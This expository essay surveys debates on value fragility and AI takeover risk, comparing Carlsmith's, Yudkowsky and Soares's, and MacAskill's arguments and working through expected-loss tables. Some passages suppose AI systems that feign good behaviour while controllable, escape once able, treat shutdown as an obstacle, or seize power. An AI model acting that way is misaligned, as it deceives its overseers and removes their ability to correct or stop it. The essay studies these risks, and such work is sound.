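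They may well be larger, since AI systems differ from people psychologically more than people differ from each other. But Carlsmith doubts that the characters current AI systems display are very far outside the human range, and thinks some could come closer than many people do to certain ideals of virtue. However, a system's behavior in conversation is only weak evidence of what it would do with unlimited power.

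The same caution applies to people. They live together despite different values, but laws, rivals and scarce resources have kept anyone from having the power to optimize the whole world alone. Carlsmith therefore suggests treating alignment partly as a problem of the balance of power. He adds that a balance alone isn't enough, because a world shared by several indifferent AI systems could still contain little of value, so someone who cares about good outcomes has to hold enough power to protect them.

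### How human-like motivations need to be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, are more pessimistic. The central claim of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas). According to the economist Robin Hanson's paraphrase in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), one of the book's main premises is that knowing how a mind evolved or what data shaped it reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances.

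This premise doesn't depend on small errors being ruinous. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book makes little use of the old fragility thesis because current technology is unlikely to get close enough to the intended objective for small errors to be the issue. He expects training to get some parts of an objective roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the states that the learned objective scores highest elsewhere to be far from what the designers wanted. In the units discussed earlier, the average error on the training data could be small while the largest error is enormous.

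Carlsmith reconstructs the book's argument in three steps. First, current methods produce AI systems with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. Second, the world such a system wants most would be nearly worthless to people. Third, a superintelligence could take control and create that world. Carlsmith has some doubts about the first step, because language models learn from human writing early in their development and so have concepts, such as honesty, that later training can use. By contrast, natural selection couldn't make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes.

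He also notes that good behavior by AI systems is evidence that alignment is easy. He thinks people who worry about alignment often don't count it, though they treat bad behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard. One reader of the essay replied that good behavior is weak evidence, because a system that wanted only reward would also behave well while people could control it, and might stop once it could escape.

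For the sake of argument, Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a nearly worthless world. His main objection is that developers don't need to build a system whose goals are safe to optimize that hard. They need one that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, which is roughly what researchers mean by a corrigible AI. Such a system uses its concepts to decide which actions are acceptable, which is more like recognizing an unfamiliar cat than creating the most catlike image possible. He expects this use to tolerate larger errors in the concepts.

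He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, yet both can be trustworthy in the situations they actually face. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of honesty could likewise be safe in practice, provided the differences don't lead it to seize power.

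The spiked proxy shows the difference between using a concept as a target and using it as a filter. A system that maximizes the proxy retains none of the value, but one that rejects every output scoring below 0.5 and picks at random from the rest retains 75% on average and picks the worst output only once in 501 times. This protection fails if the system has another goal that favors the worst output, since the filter doesn't reject it.

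Carlsmith recognizes that a system pursuing a long-term goal under a list of prohibitions may find a harmful route that the list doesn't cover. If the prohibitions carry too little weight, the system will break them when the stakes are high, and if they carry too much, it may become too cautious to be useful. Another reader adds in a comment that a system with a difficult task could come to see its operator's ability to stop it as an obstacle.

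Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to face a much greater change in circumstances than today's systems do, because its intelligence and range of options would constantly put it in situations radically unlike its training. They compare it to humans, whose evolved drives led them to invent condoms and ice cream once technology allowed it. They also argue that a system with many complicated drives would likely have at least one that is open-ended, so it would always gain something from more resources.

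Carlsmith answers that a single open-ended drive doesn't determine what the system does overall. Its other motives and the risk of failure could outweigh that drive unless taking control involves almost no risk or sacrifice. He also thinks developers may be able to increase a system's intelligence in settings where it can't do serious harm, then train and test it again before giving it more power. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems with motives nobody understands. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, though he says he was speaking only for himself.

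He concludes that there is still no proper argument for the most important claim, which is that a small error in the motives that keep a system corrigible would probably lead it to seize power. Even a complete proof that slightly wrong long-term goals are ruinous wouldn't establish this.

### Averages and distributions

Two people can agree on how much value each kind of error destroys and still expect very different results. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

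| Kind of error | Retained value | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unrelated to human values | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| One important good missing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All goods included, weights slightly wrong | 95% | 70% | 10% |

The optimist expects 70.5% of the value to survive on average, and the pessimist expects 13.5%. They already agree on how much value each error destroys, so more research on that wouldn't bring their estimates closer.

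An average can also describe an outcome that never happens. Suppose training has a 50% chance of producing a system that retains none of the value and a 50% chance of producing one that retains 0.8 of it. The average is 0.4, which neither system retains. A training method that always produces a system retaining 0.4 has the same average, but developers should respond to it differently.

If half of the possible systems are ruinous, a test that distinguishes them from the good ones is very useful. Suppose a test rejects 90% of the ruinous systems and none of the good ones. About 91% of the systems that pass are then good, and the average retained value among all that pass is 0.73. If every system retains 0.4, the same test changes nothing, and the only way to do better is to improve the objective or limit how strongly the system optimizes it.

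## The near-zero figure in estimates of AI risk

Some estimates of AI risk explicitly multiply the probability of an outcome by the value retained in it. Many others give only the probability of a catastrophe and leave readers to assume that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all value.

### From probability to expected loss

Let Pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and Rᵢ the share of value retained in it. The expected loss is

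Σ Pᵢ × (1 − Rᵢ),

where the sum covers every possible outcome. If only an AI takeover loses any value, this becomes P × (1 − R). In the table, zero is extinction, and full value is what the world would achieve without a takeover.

| Value retained after a takeover | Loss at a 5% chance | Loss at a 20% chance | Loss at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4.95% | 19.8% | 49.5% |
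| 0.3 | 3.5% | 14% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

At a 20% chance of takeover, raising the retained value, R, from 0 to 0.01 lowers the expected loss as much as cutting the chance to 19.8%. Raising R from 0 to 0.3 is equivalent to cutting the chance to 14%. A risk estimate can therefore be alarming even if R is well above zero, but an R of 0.9 would reduce the expected loss by nine-tenths. If a takeover led to a future as much worse than extinction as the future without a takeover is better than it, R would be −1 and the expected loss 40%.

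### Carlsmith's last premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (65%).
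- There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
- It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
- This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

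The first five premises in Carlsmith's estimate give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, and the sixth reduces the total to 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. A higher figure for the sixth premise can't account for the increase, because even 100% would bring the original total only to 5.4%.

That last premise depends on how much value is retained, but it only classifies the outcome as an existential catastrophe or not, without estimating the amount. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. He doesn't say how large a reduction is drastic, so his 95% is the probability that retained value falls below an unstated threshold.

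The expected loss depends on how much value must be lost for the loss to count as "drastic". If the threshold is 90%, at most 10% of the value survives disempowerment in 95% of cases, and all of it could survive in the other 5%. The average surviving value is then at most 14.5%, and the expected loss from a 5.4% chance of disempowerment is at least 4.6%. If the threshold is 50%, the average surviving value could be as high as 52.5% and the expected loss as low as 2.6%.

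Carlsmith points out another problem with defining a catastrophe by the best future still open to civilization. If an AI system controlled the world, a wonderful future would in one sense remain open because the system could choose to create it, even if it never would. Defining a catastrophe by a fall in the expected value of the future also has an odd result, because learning that the universe is smaller than expected could then count as a catastrophe.

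He writes that he hasn't thought much about the last premise, and mentions several reasons someone might reject it. Intelligent systems might all converge on similar goals, or the systems that took over might be conscious, happy or partly aligned. He doubts that intelligent systems would converge on goals just because those goals are right. A program built to lose at chess, for example, wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

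Carlsmith's total is less sensitive to this premise than to the others combined. Lowering the premise's probability from 95% to 50% would reduce the total from 5.1% to 2.7%, while low and high estimates for all the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In a shorter version of the argument, he replaces the last three steps with one premise, that deployed misaligned systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%), and so gives no separate probability for the judgment about value.

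### Questions about extinction and disempowerment

People who ask for someone's "p(doom)" usually mean the probability of human extinction this century. The answer to a survey question that covers extinction or permanent disempowerment is still a single probability. Converting it into an expected loss requires a separate estimate of how much value each outcome retains.

The wording can change the answer considerably, because a takeover need not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at around 25%, and gives an expected death toll of about half the people then alive. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, the chance of extinction by this route is 5%. Counting extinction as a total loss and every other outcome as no loss then gives an expected loss of 5%, while assuming that every takeover leaves a nearly worthless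 future gives almost 20%.

Forecasts of "existential catastrophe" cover more than extinction, but they don't specify how much value would be lost. According to the newsletter Future Matters, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 25% chance in 2022 of existential catastrophe through a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 38% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070.

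A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalls guessing in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would give a probability above 10% to a "permanent and drastic reduction in the amount of value in our future" caused by unsolved technical safety problems. This guess refers to value directly, but a future worth half as much and one worth a thousandth as much could both fit the description.

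### Estimates that put a value on takeover

Some writers do state a figure. Grace's outline of the basic case for AI risk includes the premise that a superhuman, goal-directed AI will probably want outcomes that are "about as bad as an empty universe" by human standards. The outline gives value fragility as one reason for this premise, which Grace then questions.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, takes as a starting assumption that misaligned AI takeover, like extinction, leads to a "roughly zero-value" future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines near-zero more precisely as within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100%. This definition doesn't show that a takeover would fall within that range, and the paper acknowledges that, from many perspectives, a takeover is very unlikely to be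 worth exactly zero.

The choice of baseline can make the value zero by definition. If an AI system fills space with worthless structures, and aliens would otherwise have put some of that space to good use, the AI has destroyed value and its contribution is negative. To avoid this complication, Forethought suggests measuring value relative to a takeover by unconscious AI systems with a worthless goal, such as making paperclips. A paperclip future is then worth exactly zero, whether or not aliens would have used the space.

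Estimates between zero and full value are rare and informal. In one online debate, a commenter guessed that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of a future under human control, compared with 50% to 90% for aliens. He gave a takeover perhaps a 25% chance, which implies an expected loss of 17.5% to 22.5% of that value. His opponent valued unaligned AI built immediately at 15% of aligned AI built immediately.

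They disagreed more about the reasons. The commenter who preferred aliens argued that a successful takeover would be strong evidence that people had failed to give the AI good aims, and that training might have rewarded it for tricking its overseers. His opponent found it odd to expect systems trained on human writing to have stranger values than aliens. Neither claimed much precision. One had spent about a day on the question, and the other said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

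### Why a good future might still fall far short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures could be worth little compared with the best one, even without a takeover. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%. They ask how common mostly great futures would be if humanity survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome.

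Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in freedom, peace and abundance, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that one mistake could still cost such a society most of its potential value, perhaps without anyone noticing:

- People might own conscious digital minds and treat them as software. Alternatively, they might give them full voting rights and soon be outnumbered, which would be ruinous if distinctively human values matter most.
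- Society might create vast numbers of blissful minds with no friendships or achievements. If bliss is all that matters, a society devoted to friendship and achievement would be the wasteful one.
- The population might be far too small, or its members' lives too short.

Often no choice is safe on every moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that serious moral errors have been normal throughout history, and that people who lived with slavery or the subjugation of women often didn't see them as wrong.

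They explain this fragility with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each ranging from 0 to 1. The table compares the product of ten factors with two other ways of combining them. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product.

| State of the ten factors | Product | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
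| All at 99% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| All at 90% | 35% | 90% | 90% |
| All at 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 1% | 63% | 90% |

If value is the product of ten equal factors, each must reach about 93% for the future to be mostly great. The geometric mean of the factors ranks every possible future in the same order as the product, so the two measures differ only in how they rank gambles. Consider a gamble between the best future and extinction. A future with every factor at 50% is as good as a 1-in-1,024 chance of the best future if value is the product, but as good as a 50% chance if value is the geometric mean. A list of possible flaws can't show which measure is right.

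The essay also includes a model with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.03. Half of all futures are worth less than 0.01. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48.

Much of the near-zero figure comes from assuming that the factors are independent. Ten independent factors give an average value of 0.1%, but if all ten always had the same value, the average would be 9%. The assumed range matters even more. If the factors were still independent but each fell between 80% and 100%, the average would be 35%. The model is therefore of little use for estimating how much value an AI system would retain until someone estimates how well training captures each factor and whether its errors tend to occur together.

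### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, though the reasons differ between views.

If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future must use most of the resources within reach almost perfectly. This argument depends on the expectation that the best uses of matter and energy will be far better than nearly all others, just as a few experiences seem vastly better than ordinary ones.

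Views with an upper limit on value can also be fussy if they count good and bad things separately. Suppose a utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, and equally intense bad things around one star get halfway to an equally distant lower limit. Then a civilization that fills every reachable star system but one with good things, and has bad things in the last, can achieve at most half of the possible value.

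A mostly great future is easier to reach on a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view's implications strange. A million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things would cancel out, leaving a future as bad as extinction. Adding a utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great.

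Someone unsure which view is right has to combine them. In one example, a person gives equal credence to three views, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The simple average is 0.53, but this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give more influence to the view with the lowest figure.

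### Objections to the low figures

The low percentages imply that a guaranteed wonderful future is worth less than half as much as the best one. If so, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than the guarantee. Many people would reject this conclusion, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitive. Someone who refuses the gamble can agree that everything they list is a flaw and still deny that the flaws remove most of the value.

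A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objects that people don't agree on what "best" means, and that whoever controlled the first superintelligence could substitute their own definition. This objection is a problem for any single figure for retained value, including zero.

A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one also need not be barren or hollow, as a reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions. The common-sense utopia, for example, is worth 0.0001 of the best future, within the range that Forethought calls near-zero, but its inhabitants would be very happy.

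A narrow target also does not imply a low expected value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares good futures to aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, because developers select for particular behavior instead of drawing goals at random.

### The value of the alternative

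If futures under human control also fall far short of the best, an AI takeover would destroy less value. As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-zero future, and that the future is then worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of a near-zero future would add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Leaving that risk unchanged but making every other future the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

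If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of a surviving future, these two gains are (1 − S)F and S(1 − F). The second is larger whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill therefore notes in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that his comparison holds as long as existential risk is below 90%, though the argument weakens as the risk rises.

The same takeover can therefore cause an expected loss of 20% of the value of a human-run future, but only 2% of the best feasible value. If the AI retained 30% of what people would have achieved, the losses would be 14% and 1.4%. A fussy moral view lowers the value of most human-run futures as well as most AI-run ones, so it doesn't by itself make a takeover worse than the alternative.

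The loss could be smaller still if catastrophe is more likely in badly run worlds. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2% risk and a future worth 19%, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If a catastrophe is prevented, there is a 95% chance that it would have happened in the badly run world. The future saved is therefore worth 1.9% on average, instead of the 10% average across the two worlds.

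### Takeover and lawful control

As Carlsmith argues, a takeover may not require fragile value. Fragile value could also cause losses without a takeover, for example if people lawfully handed over more and more decisions to AI systems with slightly wrong aims. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate doesn't cover this possibility because it leaves out catastrophes that don't center on misaligned power-seeking.

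Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover in which no value survives. In the other 80% of cases, AI systems lawfully run most of the world with small errors in their aims that nobody corrects.

| Value retained under lawful control | Loss from takeover | Loss under lawful control | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
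| 0.01 | 20% | 79.2% | 99.2% |

Fragility matters most here because lawful control is the more likely outcome. Someone who thinks any small, uncorrected error ruins the future, and expects lawful systems to have such errors, should put the expected loss near 100%. To keep it near 20%, they need a reason to expect a better result without a takeover, such as the possibility that people correct the errors in time or that the systems don't optimize hard enough for the errors to matter.

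An estimate of the value retained after a takeover doesn't apply directly to lawful control. Systems that seize power probably have worse aims on average than systems that don't, and under lawful control people can still change course.

### When the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 matters

If the chance of takeover is 20%, the expected loss of value is 19.98% when a takeover retains 0.001 of the value and 19.8% when it retains 0.01. Changing the probability of takeover by less than 0.2 percentage points would have the same effect, and no one can estimate that probability nearly so precisely. The difference between the two retained values therefore hardly matters when deciding whether preventing a takeover is worthwhile.

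The near-zero figure matters more in a choice between two bad outcomes. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares an AI takeover with one by a person or small group using AI. It suggests that AI systems might live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, since current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. It also warns that future systems will be trained more for economic output, which could make them less nice.

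Suppose the future retains 0.01 of its full value after an AI takeover and 0.001 after a human takeover. A policy that shifts probability between the two should then favor the AI takeover, because that future is worth ten times as much. But shifting one percentage point of probability from human to AI takeover adds only 0.009% of full value, while shifting the same probability from either takeover to no takeover adds about 1%.

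Small values also matter if a human-run future would achieve little. If it would achieve only 0.02 of the best feasible value, for example, an AI future worth 0.001 would lose 95% of what people would have achieved, and one worth 0.01 would lose half.

The difference can change whether a takeover counts as a catastrophe. By Forethought's definition, a future worth 0.001 is near-zero but one worth 0.01 isn't. In MacAskill's example, if the 20% risk consisted entirely of takeovers worth 0.01, the chance of survival would rise from 80% to 100%, and the average value of a surviving future would fall from 10% to 8.2%. The reported existential risk would be zero, even though the takeovers would be just as likely and just as bad.
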